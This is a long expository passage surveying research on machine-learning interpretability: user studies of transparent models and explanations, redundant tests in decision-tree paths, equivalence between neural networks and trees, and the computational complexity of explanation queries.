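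Recent work has not settled the comparison. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to look at a tree and work out which moves it would make in Ms. Pac-Man, but did not test a network in the same way.

### Predicting after the tree disappears

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested what people could predict from memory by hiding the explanation in some of the trials. Their 340 participants predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six measurements. The network's outputs were just "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine helped little. To approximate the network, some participants saw a small decision tree, some saw the weights of a linear model, and others saw a mixture. The tree and the linear model each agreed with the network in 90% of the trials, so someone who followed either one perfectly would score 90%.

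With the tree on the screen, people were right about 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines. With the tree hidden, they were right 64% of the time on both, where guessing would give 50%. Much of their success had depended on seeing the tree, even though the trees were only two or three questions deep and participants had seen them repeatedly and received feedback on their answers. These participants had also passed a comprehension check that excluded another 300 people.

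Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wines, people who had learned from weights were right 72% of the time without them, compared with 64% for the tree. For mushrooms, where the network's behaviour was further from a weighted sum, people were right 79% of the time with the tree visible, compared with 66% for the weights. Neither was best for both data sets, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of rules and weights also conflict.

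Interviews with 24 students suggest why weights were easier to remember. To use a tree from memory, a person must recall each question, its threshold and where each answer leads. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Students who used weights could forget the numbers and remember only that a wide mushroom points one way and a tall one the other. This rule is crude, but it applies to every input, which is similar to Räz's argument that a linear model behaves the same way everywhere.

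Reversing the network's output was harder. When participants had to change one measurement of a wine to switch the network's answer, those with weights succeeded 44% of the time and those with trees 27%. The trees gave exact thresholds but only approximated the network, so crossing a threshold often did not change the network's answer.

Even experts with a simple model in front of them can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan the weights of logistic regressions with only two inputs. The participants also saw one example with its output, and had to say how the output would change if one of the inputs changed. This is hard because a logistic regression converts its weighted sum into a probability along a curve, so the effect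 of a weight depends on the starting probability. With a weight of 1.61, raising an input by one unit takes a person with a 10% risk to about 36%, a rise of 26 percentage points, but takes a person with a 25% risk to about 63%, a rise of 38 points.

When asked how large the change would be, participants most often answered "don't know", and few of their answers were correct. Dervovic and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the bend with a straight line, so the same weight adds 31 points for everyone until the risk reaches 100%. Most answers about that version were correct, but when asked which of the two models was easier to use, participants most often said neither.

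## A transparent price model and the mistakes its users missed

People who use a model to make decisions need to be able to work out its output and notice when that output is wrong. Seeing inside the model ought to help them notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered all four, putting their hypotheses on record before running them.

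Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, and most had a model to help them. The short version of the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The long version keeps these numbers and adds weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. For each version, one group saw the formula and another saw only the features the model used and its prediction. A fifth group had no model.

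Slack and colleagues compared different models, so their results could reflect either the type of model or the amount of arithmetic. In this study, everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. The researchers also chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception. Only the presentation varied, and the researchers assigned it at random, so a reliable difference between the groups has to come from the presentation. The hidden model was also a simple formula, but as far as the participants knew, it could have been a neural network.

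### Predicting the model and following it

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and then the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the average results for the first ten new apartments, which had ordinary layouts.

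| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula, shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Long formula, shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Short formula, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Long formula, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

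People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output most accurately. Their average error was still $132,000. Anyone who did the sum correctly would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, so many of them probably estimated instead of calculating. People who saw the long formula did worse than those who had only the practice examples.

People did not follow the short, visible formula significantly more closely than the long, hidden one, though the researchers had expected them to. Following the short formula more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On these ten apartments it was wrong by less than $180,000 on average, while every group of people was wrong by more than $230,000. Having a model made people's estimates much more accurate, but seeing how it worked did not improve them further.

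### Too many bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice the model making a mistake. Both formulas overprice small apartments with several bathrooms. The short one adds $350,000 for each bathroom, even in an apartment with one bedroom. One of the two apartments was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The short formula priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model priced it at $1.5 million. The short formula would have priced it at $816,000 if it had only one bathroom.

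The researchers expected people who saw a formula to be better at correcting these predictions, but they were worse at it for the invented apartment. People who saw the short formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost as high as the model's prediction, while the other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Across both formula lengths, people who saw a formula stayed significantly closer to the model's prediction than people who did not.

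An invented apartment has no sale price, so nobody can check how wrong $1.5 million is. Estimates for the real apartment can be compared with its sale price, but those results are less clear. People who saw a formula estimated the price less accurately than people who did not, and people with no model did best. But the groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. That measure treats estimates above and below the prediction alike, which may be why the two results differ.

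New York's unusual prices did not cause the pattern. When the researchers divided the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new people, those who saw the short formula again predicted the model's output best and corrected it least on the three-bathroom apartment. They valued the apartment at $146,000, while the model predicted $150,000.

### Why seeing the formula made things worse

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's prediction next to their own estimate and could revise it. Someone who changed an estimate from $1.0 million to $1.25 million after seeing a prediction of $1.5 million had moved halfway. People moved about as far towards the predictions of the short, visible formula as towards those of the long, hidden one. This time, people who saw a formula were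 no worse than the others at correcting the predictions for the two unusual apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload, because a screen full of weights and sums may distract people from the apartment itself, whereas people who have already priced it without a model have had to look at its rooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. In the first two experiments, people estimated the price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those with the short formula had guessed the prediction accurately, so the number in front of them was much too high. Those who couldn't see a formula seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a better starting point for their own estimate.

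The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between the two explanations. The researchers removed that anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction, and they used only the short formula. For each unusual apartment, they used a note to tell half the participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and to ask them to take this into account. They also invented a second apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

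| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Formula shown, no note | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Formula hidden, no note | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula shown, with note | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, with note | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the note, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the note, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one. This would be expected if the formula had distracted people from the bathrooms. But the note also told people which predictions to doubt, and the researchers did not record where participants looked or how they reasoned. Some may have noticed all three bathrooms and taken the $350,000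 for each as a good reason for the high price.

Knowing what a model will predict is different from knowing when it is wrong. A person can work out from the formula alone that the model will price the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million. To judge whether that price is wrong, they also need to know what buyers would pay for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, and to think of using that knowledge. The participants had little chance to learn this weakness from experience, because none of the practice apartments had so many bathrooms for their bedrooms and the test didn't show them real prices.

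The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. They had tried versions of the first two, but not the third.

### Experts looking for faults

The participants were lay people doing one short task with one kind of model. In the final version of the paper, from 2021, the researchers warn that results might differ for experts, other tasks, or models such as decision trees and neural networks. Details of the formulas may also have affected the results. People with the short formula could see six facts that it ignored, and the long formula subtracted money for extra rooms, which may have looked like a mistake.

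A defender of transparent models can also reply that experts do find errors by reading them, if they have time. The researchers designed the trap apartments after seeing that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Similarly, doctors questioned the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, and *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool that lets experts edit a model once they have found such a pattern. But these people were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing apartments, which is closer to how most people use a model.

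In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a sum of curves, the type of model that Caruana and colleagues had applied to pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, which explains a black box by dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Caruana was one of the researchers, so the study was not run by opponents of transparent models.

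The task contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, the researchers had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were too old for present-day use | 10 |
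| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The spike at age 38 | 4 |
| The data recorded education twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal job | 1 |

On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who used the curves saw the faulty spike at 38 but took it as a fact about income, remarking, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

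Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each chart had an axis for a score, such as the number of points a feature adds to a prediction. When asked what the axis represented, 2% to 6% of participants described it accurately, depending on the chart, and about half misunderstood it completely. Nearly half the participants saw some charts with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to put it into use. Across all participants, about two-thirds leaned towards using the model.

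The survey also found that people who used the curves read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. People with more experience of machine learning also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. So expertise helps, but the professionals in the first study still missed most of the problems during a session meant for examining the model. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay people trusted interpretability tools too much and misjudged the data and the model.

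### Whether people decide better with transparent models

More recent experiments have not found a dependable benefit from transparency. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants forecast bike demand with a model whose workings were either visible or hidden. Their average error did not differ significantly between the transparent model (109) and the black box (116). Seeing the workings did not make people choose the model more often either. How much people could adjust the model's predictions did significantly affect their errors.

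Explanations of single predictions can also make people too trusting. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Participants accepted an AI's recommendations more often when they came with explanations, even when the recommendations were wrong. People and the AI together still did better than the AI alone. The paper also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

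Even when explanations improve decisions, people may not have learned anything about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made people more accurate, but so did highlighting words at random. Any highlighting may make people read more carefully, or follow the AI more, which helps if the AI is usually right. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from understanding of the model if they compare an explanation only with no explanation.

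Transparency can also cause the opposite mistake, where people reject a correct prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that detect concepts people can name and then use them to make a prediction. The results suggest that people may reject a correct prediction when they see that the model got a concept wrong. When people could correct the concepts themselves, the model's concept errors had almost no effect on people's accuracy. This was an exploratory analysis with at most two wrong concepts per case, so the evidence is weak. But it fits the apartment experiments, since in both cases people can't judge whether a prediction is right only by whether the steps behind it look right.

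## Decision paths that contain irrelevant tests

A reader can follow every step of a decision path correctly and still get the wrong reason for the output. Suppose a clinic uses a decision tree to refer patients to a specialist if they have any of ten warning signs. The tree checks for the signs in order and stops at the first one present. For a patient with only the tenth sign, the path contains ten tests, but the first nine are irrelevant because the tenth sign is enough for a referral on its own.

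A set of features is a sufficient reason for an output if their values guarantee it whatever the other features are. Here the tenth sign alone is a sufficient reason. With n signs, a patient who has only the last one follows a path of n tests, and n − 1 of them are irrelevant. The extra conditions also hide how the tree treats other patients. The full path covers one of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes-or-no answers, whereas "has the tenth sign" covers 512.

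Smaller models also contain irrelevant tests. The bank's loan tree tests income first, so an applicant with a high income and debt is refused after two tests, though debt alone guarantees refusal. In the rule list for predicting rearrest, someone with five previous offences reaches the third rule only if they don't fit the first two, which both depend on age. But the list predicts rearrest for anyone with five previous offences, whatever their age.

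### Why a smaller tree doesn't solve the problem

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) defines an irreducible explanation of a path as a set of features that the path tests and that are enough to guarantee its output. Every input that passes the path's tests on those features gets that output, and removing any one feature from the set must break this guarantee. A path is redundant if it also tests features outside the set.

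They prove that no rearrangement of a tree like the clinic's can remove the redundancy. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a yes must end in a referral, and a no leaves the same task with nine signs. This repeats until one path includes tests for all ten. For n signs, even the smallest correct tree therefore has a path n times as long as the reason for its output, and n has no upper limit.

This theorem is about the worst path. If each sign is present in half of all patients, independently of the others, half of the patients stop after one question, and patients answer about one irrelevant question on average. If the signs are rare and equally common, nearly every referred patient has just one sign, and referred patients answer about 4.5 irrelevant questions on average.

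Some trees have no redundant paths. A tree for "exactly one of these two signs" must test both signs on every path because changing either answer reverses the output. Izza and colleagues show that trees without redundancy correspond to a narrow class of logical formulas, in which the formula for each output is a list of alternatives. No alternative contains an unnecessary condition, and no input fits two alternatives. The clinic's rule is outside this class because a patient with two signs has two separate reasons for a referral.

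The loan tree is outside it too, as is any tree with two outputs and two questions about different yes-or-no features, where one answer to the first question ends the path. One answer to the second question must lead to the same output as that early ending. That answer is enough by itself to determine the output, so the first question is irrelevant for everyone who gives it.

### How common redundant paths are

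Izza and colleagues tested trees learned from 67 public data sets by two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. Interpretable AI, which aims to produce readable trees, was limited to six questions per path. On average, 32.1% of its paths were redundant, and these covered 20.1% of all possible inputs. For ITI, the averages were 46.9% and 37.7%. The input percentages count all possible inputs rather than real cases, so they do not measure the share of actual people who would get a redundant explanation.

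They also checked published trees from programs that search for the best small tree, including OSDT (by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer) and its successor GOSDT. The last column of the table gives the average share of irrelevant features on the redundant paths.

| Data | Program | Paths | Redundant paths | Irrelevant features on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Interpretable AI | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 75% | 43% |
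| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | OSDT | 5 | 60% | 33% |
| Artificial logic puzzle (monk2) | GOSDT | 9 | 55% | 31% |
| Printed letters | Interpretable AI | 64 | 1% | 20% |
| Handwritten digits | Interpretable AI | 61 | 0% | – |

The trees for letters and digits show that redundancy is not inevitable in a large tree. This is probably because they have 26 and ten possible outputs, respectively, and changing the answer to one test is more likely to change the output when there are many possible outputs.

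Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, and every one had at least one redundant path. The share of a tree's paths that were redundant ranged from 11% to 80%. Eight of the trees each had three endings, like the loan tree, and one redundant path. The examples are not a random sample, but they include trees that teachers have used to show students how readable these models are.

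Deep trees can contain many more irrelevant tests. In a tree learned from thyroid data, one path had length 40, but five or six features were enough to guarantee its output. In another tree, with 9,969 nodes, nine features were enough for a path of length 48. Some of these features may appear in several tests, because ITI often tests the same feature more than once on a path.

An irrelevant test can also give a false impression. One published tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two previous offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The path lists the clean juvenile record as a condition, as if it counted against the person. But age and the number of offences alone guarantee the prediction, so a juvenile record would not have changed it.

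### Removing the irrelevant tests

Izza and colleagues describe a simple procedure for finding an irreducible explanation:

1. Start with all the features tested on the path.
2. Drop one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Search the tree for a path to a different output that an input could now follow while still passing the remaining tests.
4. If there is such a path, put the feature back. Otherwise leave it out.
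5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features.

The tic-tac-toe tree in the table has a path with five tests. It leads to a yes if there is no X in the centre, top left or bottom left, but there is one in the bottom right and one in the top right. Three paths in the tree lead to a no:

- Path A requires no X in the centre, top left or bottom right.
- Path B requires an X in the bottom right, but none in the centre, top left, bottom left or top right.
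- Path C requires an X in the top left, but none in the centre, bottom left or top right.

| Square dropped | Paths to "no" that become possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | none | leave out |
| Top left | none | leave out |
| Bottom right | A | keep |
| Bottom left | none | leave out |
| Top right | B and C | keep |

An X in the bottom right and another in the top right therefore guarantee a yes, so the other three tests are irrelevant. OSDT found the best small tree by its own measure, but that measure doesn't penalise irrelevant tests on a path.

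The procedure searches the tree once for each feature on the path, so it runs in polynomial time, at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds for each Interpretable AI tree, while training the tree took about 70 seconds.

The procedure finds one reason for the output, but there may be many others that are just as good. Dropping the features in a different order can give a different irreducible explanation. In one tree learned from the coil2000 data set, a path of length ten had 39 irreducible explanations, each with two to four features. An irreducible explanation is also not necessarily the shortest one, and finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

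### The same function drawn as different trees

The bank could instead ask about debt first. The new tree would make the same decisions, but the reasons on some of its paths would be different. Both trees reject an applicant with a low income and debt, but the applicant's path in the original tree tests only income, while the path in the new one tests only debt. Either problem is sufficient for a refusal, so an applicant who fixes only the one on the path will be refused again.

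McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Training programs usually choose arbitrarily between equivalent trees, and the choice can affect what people conclude from the model. A common measure of a feature's importance adds up how much each question about that feature helps separate the outputs. If all four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, then by this measure debt is twice as important as income in the original tree but half as important in the new one.

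Equivalent trees also inflate the number of good models. This matters because Rudin, who worked on this paper too, argues that many data sets have a very large number of good models. On the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues found an average of 12,785 nearly optimal trees with at most three questions per path. These trees computed only 2,135 different functions, so about five in six were duplicates. Many of the duplicates were trivial because both answers to their final question led to the same output. The result lowers Rudin's count but doesn't undermine the argument, since 2,135 is still a lot of good models.

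McTavish and colleagues propose replacing the tree with a short logical formula whose conditions can be checked in any order. For the bank, the formula is "refuse if income is low or there is debt; grant if income is high and there is no debt". The formula also works with some missing data. If the bank knows that an applicant has debt but doesn't know their income, the original tree can't get past its first question, while the formula gives a refusal. When the researchers deleted each value with a probability of 50%, their method could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path.

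Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept that duplicate trees are a problem but object to this way of finding them. The method first lists every irreducible reason for an output, then looks for the smallest collection that covers all cases. The list can be enormous. In one example, an input with seven features keeps its output as long as the seventh feature and at least one feature from each of three pairs stay the same. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 irreducible reasons, and each further pair doubles the number while adding only six nodes to the tree. They ran the formula program on a 45-node tree of this kind and stopped it after more than 41 hours.

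Their alternative compares the trees directly, checking each path in one tree against every path in the other that has a different output. If some input could follow both paths, the trees disagree about that input. If there is no such pair of paths, the trees are equivalent. The comparison took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also argue that the formula method could give wrong answers, though they don't show that it has. A function can have several shortest formulas, so software that chose between them inconsistently could report two equivalent trees as different. McTavish and colleagues had already required the software to choose consistently, and their proof is valid under that condition. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally guaranteed that the software does so, although they acknowledge that McTavish and colleagues checked its code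 and tested it.

The objection about speed is stronger, but it matters mainly for large trees. McTavish and colleagues mostly used trees with at most three tests per path, and they expected their method to be efficient only for trees with few leaves. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, with 161 nodes and 20 features, would be too large for it.

The reply also proves that trees computing the same function have the same full set of irreducible reasons, even if their paths differ. However, that set can be far too long for anyone to read.

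### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) lists the interpretability of decision trees among the misconceptions of the field. If paths are full of irrelevant tests, trees need explaining like any other model, contrary to the usual claim that the path is itself the explanation. This challenges Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead of black boxes with added explanations, since a tree would also need an added explanation, though one guaranteed to be correct.

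Izza and colleagues also offer a more favourable reading, that trees are good models because this repair is fast. For rule lists and random forests, finding even one irreducible explanation is hard in the worst case, although Marques-Silva reports that modern logic programs often find one. For medium-sized and large neural networks, it has been a challenge since 2019. On this view, the advantage of trees is that a computer can quickly find a short explanation, so people have been right to prefer them but wrong to credit the path that a person can see.

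Both readings equate interpretability with short explanations, as Izza and colleagues say explicitly. A path with redundant tests is still correct, because its conditions guarantee the output. Someone checking the computer's work needs the whole path, including the irrelevant tests. Short explanations matter more to a doctor who wants to know which symptoms were decisive, or to anyone who wants to predict what the tree will do with similar patients.

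Izza and colleagues counted features but did not test readers, so we can't tell from their results how often irrelevant tests mislead people. Lage and colleagues did test people and found that extra lines did little harm, but they asked participants to apply the rules, not to judge which conditions had mattered.

Even an irreducible explanation applies only to the inputs that satisfy it. For the clinic's patient, the procedure would return "has the tenth sign", which doesn't predict the output for the 512 combinations of answers without that sign. The rule "refer anyone with at least one sign" predicts the output for all 1,024 combinations.

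## Rewriting a neural network as a decision tree

A computer can rewrite many neural networks as decision trees that give exactly the same outputs, so if every decision tree were interpretable, those networks would be too. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, proved this equivalence for any network with piecewise linear activation functions. Aytekin concluded that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the view of them as black boxes is obsolete.

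### One question for each unit

The conversion is easy to see in a network of rectified linear units, a very common kind. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, in which case we say the unit is on. Otherwise it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs, because those units only add up weighted inputs and the rest contribute nothing.

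Take a small network that detects whether a patient has exactly one of two warning signs. The inputs a and b are 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units. Unit P computes a + b, unit Q computes a + b − 1, and both replace a negative total with zero. The output is P − 2Q. The equivalent tree asks whether each unit is on:

1. Is a + b above 0? If not, both units are off and the output is 0.
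2. If it is, is a + b − 1 above 0? If not, only P is on and the output is a + b.
3. If both totals are above 0, the output is (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1), which simplifies to 2 − a − b.

A patient with one sign gets a 1, and a patient with both gets a 0. In a network with more layers, the tree tests one layer at a time. Once its tests have determined which units in a layer are on, the outputs of those units are weighted sums of the original inputs, so whether a unit in the next layer is on depends on another weighted sum of those inputs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a procedure of this kind and proves that the resulting tree always matches the network.

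Each hidden unit adds a question to every path and can double the number of endings. Aytekin notes that 64 units allow 2⁶⁴ endings, or about 18 quintillion. The tree can leave out impossible combinations, such as Q being on while P is off. Aytekin trained a small network to square a number and cut its tree from 16 endings to five this way. How much this saves depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each unit in a single layer divides the plane along a line, and 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 pieces, one for each combination that can occur. With 64 inputs, all 18 quintillion combinations can occur.

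The questions are also harder to read than those in an ordinary tree, because each can involve a weighted sum of all the inputs. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues made the conversion faster and extended it to more kinds of network. But they warn that the trees may be too complex to understand and that networks for images may still be too large to convert. They use the tree mainly to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. On problems with known answers, their figures were correct while those from popular estimation methods were not, though they admit that an input's "importance" can mean several things.

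A complete record of a calculation can be useless to a reader. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that any program could print the contents of the computer's memory at every step, and any neural network could print all its weights and the output of every unit. For all but trivial problems, nobody could understand the printout. Aytekin's tree contains the same information in a different format.

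### Odd or even

An ordinary tree, which tests one input at a time, can be exponentially larger than the network it copies. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones among n bits (inputs of 0 or 1) is odd. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a path that skipped a bit would give the wrong output for one of that bit's two values. Every path must therefore test all n bits, and every combination of bits needs its own ending, which makes 1,024 endings for 10 bits and 1,048,576 for 20.

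A network needs only n hidden units to compute whether the number of ones among n bits is odd or even. Each unit adds up the bits, subtracts a different whole number (from 0 to n − 1), and replaces a negative result with zero. The output starts with the value of the unit that subtracts 0, then alternately subtracts and adds twice the value of each later unit. If three bits are all ones, the units give 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, which means odd. If two of the three are ones, the units give 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, which means even. The warning-sign network is the two-bit version. The 20-bit version has 20 hidden units and 440 weights and constants.

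Each path through the tree with a million leaves covers only one input. Someone who realises that the tree checks for odd numbers can predict every output, but no single path contains that rule.

Aytekin's conversion produces a much smaller tree for parity because its questions can use the sum of all the bits, such as "Is the total above 0?" or "Is it above 1?" For 20 bits, the tree has only 21 endings. Letting branches rejoin also saves space. A diagram that tests the bits in order only needs separate branches for whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, so it has 39 questions for 20 bits.

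Turning a tree into a network adds comparatively little size. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) describes a three-layer network that copies a tree, with one unit in the first layer for each of the tree's questions. The network can also be much smaller than the tree. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings whose questions test weighted sums.

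### Diagonals and boxes

Trees can also need many questions for a rule with only two inputs. Suppose a bank grants a loan whenever an applicant's income is greater than their debt, and both amounts are between 0 and $100,000. A single unit in a neural network can apply this rule by subtracting debt from income. The boundary between approval and refusal is a diagonal line on a graph of income against debt. An ordinary tree can divide the graph only horizontally or vertically, so it must approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If applicants are spread evenly over the graph, a staircase with 25 equal steps needs 50 endings and gives the wrong decision for 1% of applicants. Reducing the errors to 0.1% takes 500 endings.

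Neural networks have difficulty reproducing the rectangular boxes into which a decision tree divides its inputs. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box, while such a network's output changes gradually, and a steeper change takes larger weights. Kumar proved that no network with a finite total weight can reproduce the jump exactly, however many units it has. Matching the tree's decisions is much easier, because the network's score only has to reach a fixed cut-off everywhere inside the box and nowhere outside it. Kumar constructed a smooth score that does this. Two models can therefore agree on every decision while their scores differ, which matters when the score is read as a probability.

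### The cost of answering questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer three questions about them. They imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers:

- **Smallest change:** What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision? An author might need to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
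- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? The journal might reject every paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- **Number of completions:** If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to acceptance? The journal might accept only one in 20 of the papers that don't cite it.

They defined one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is in some complexity class for the first and hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. They applied this definition to models with yes-or-no features. Each decision point in their tree-like diagrams tests one feature, no path tests the same feature twice, and branches can rejoin. Their perceptrons are single units, like the one in the loan example, and their networks consist of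 rectified linear units.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In plain words, the classes mean:

- **Polynomial time:** The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square.
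- **NP-complete:** A computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method always finds one quickly.
- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** Even checking a proposed answer is hard. To confirm a sufficient reason for a network's output, a computer has to rule out every combination of the other features that would change it.
- **#P-complete:** The computer has to count all the solutions, which theorists believe is harder still.

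Trees do better than networks on all three questions, assuming that these complexity classes differ, as most computer scientists believe. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for trees. Perceptrons do better than trees on that question but worse at counting, so neither of the two is more interpretable overall.

The fast method for finding the smallest change in a tree works upwards from the endings and visits each question only once. At each question, it calculates how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach the opposite output from there. For example, in the bank's original tree, an applicant who has debt and a low income is one change away from approval at the question about debt. The applicant's income would also have to change to reach that question, so the total is two.

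Questions about networks are harder to answer because networks can copy any logic circuit without becoming much larger. A unit that computes 1 − x acts as "not", and a unit that adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1 acts as "and". Questions about networks therefore include questions about every logic formula. Even for a perceptron, counting the inputs that produce a given output is hard, because it is like counting the ways to pack items of different weights into a bag with a weight limit. If all the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count the inputs quickly.

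Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. Finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six, provided that the weights have limited precision and a further assumption about complexity classes holds.

All these results concern the worst case, and a computer rather than a person answers the questions. Barceló and colleagues present their definition as a way to test common opinion about which models are interpretable, and do not claim it is the right definition.

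### A fast method on an enormous tree

Finding the smallest change is harder for a network than for its equivalent tree, even though the answer for any given input is the same for both. This is because Barceló and colleagues measure computing time against the size of the model. To count the accepted inputs for 20-bit parity, their method for trees has to visit about a million endings, and trying every input on the 20-unit network also takes about a million runs. The method is fast relative to the size of the tree, but it requires writing out the tree first. With 100 bits, the tree would have about 10³⁰ endings, too many for any computer to store.

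Parity has a small diagram if branches can rejoin, but the table implies that no fast program can find such a diagram for every network. With such a program, we could quickly find the smallest change for any network by converting the network to a diagram and then using the fast method for diagrams. That would quickly solve an NP-complete problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

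Small trees do have an advantage. Suppose a bank can choose between a tree with 50 endings and an equally accurate network with 50 units. With the tree, a computer can always quickly find the fewest things a rejected applicant would have to change to be approved, which isn't guaranteed with the network.

### Whole models, forests and curves

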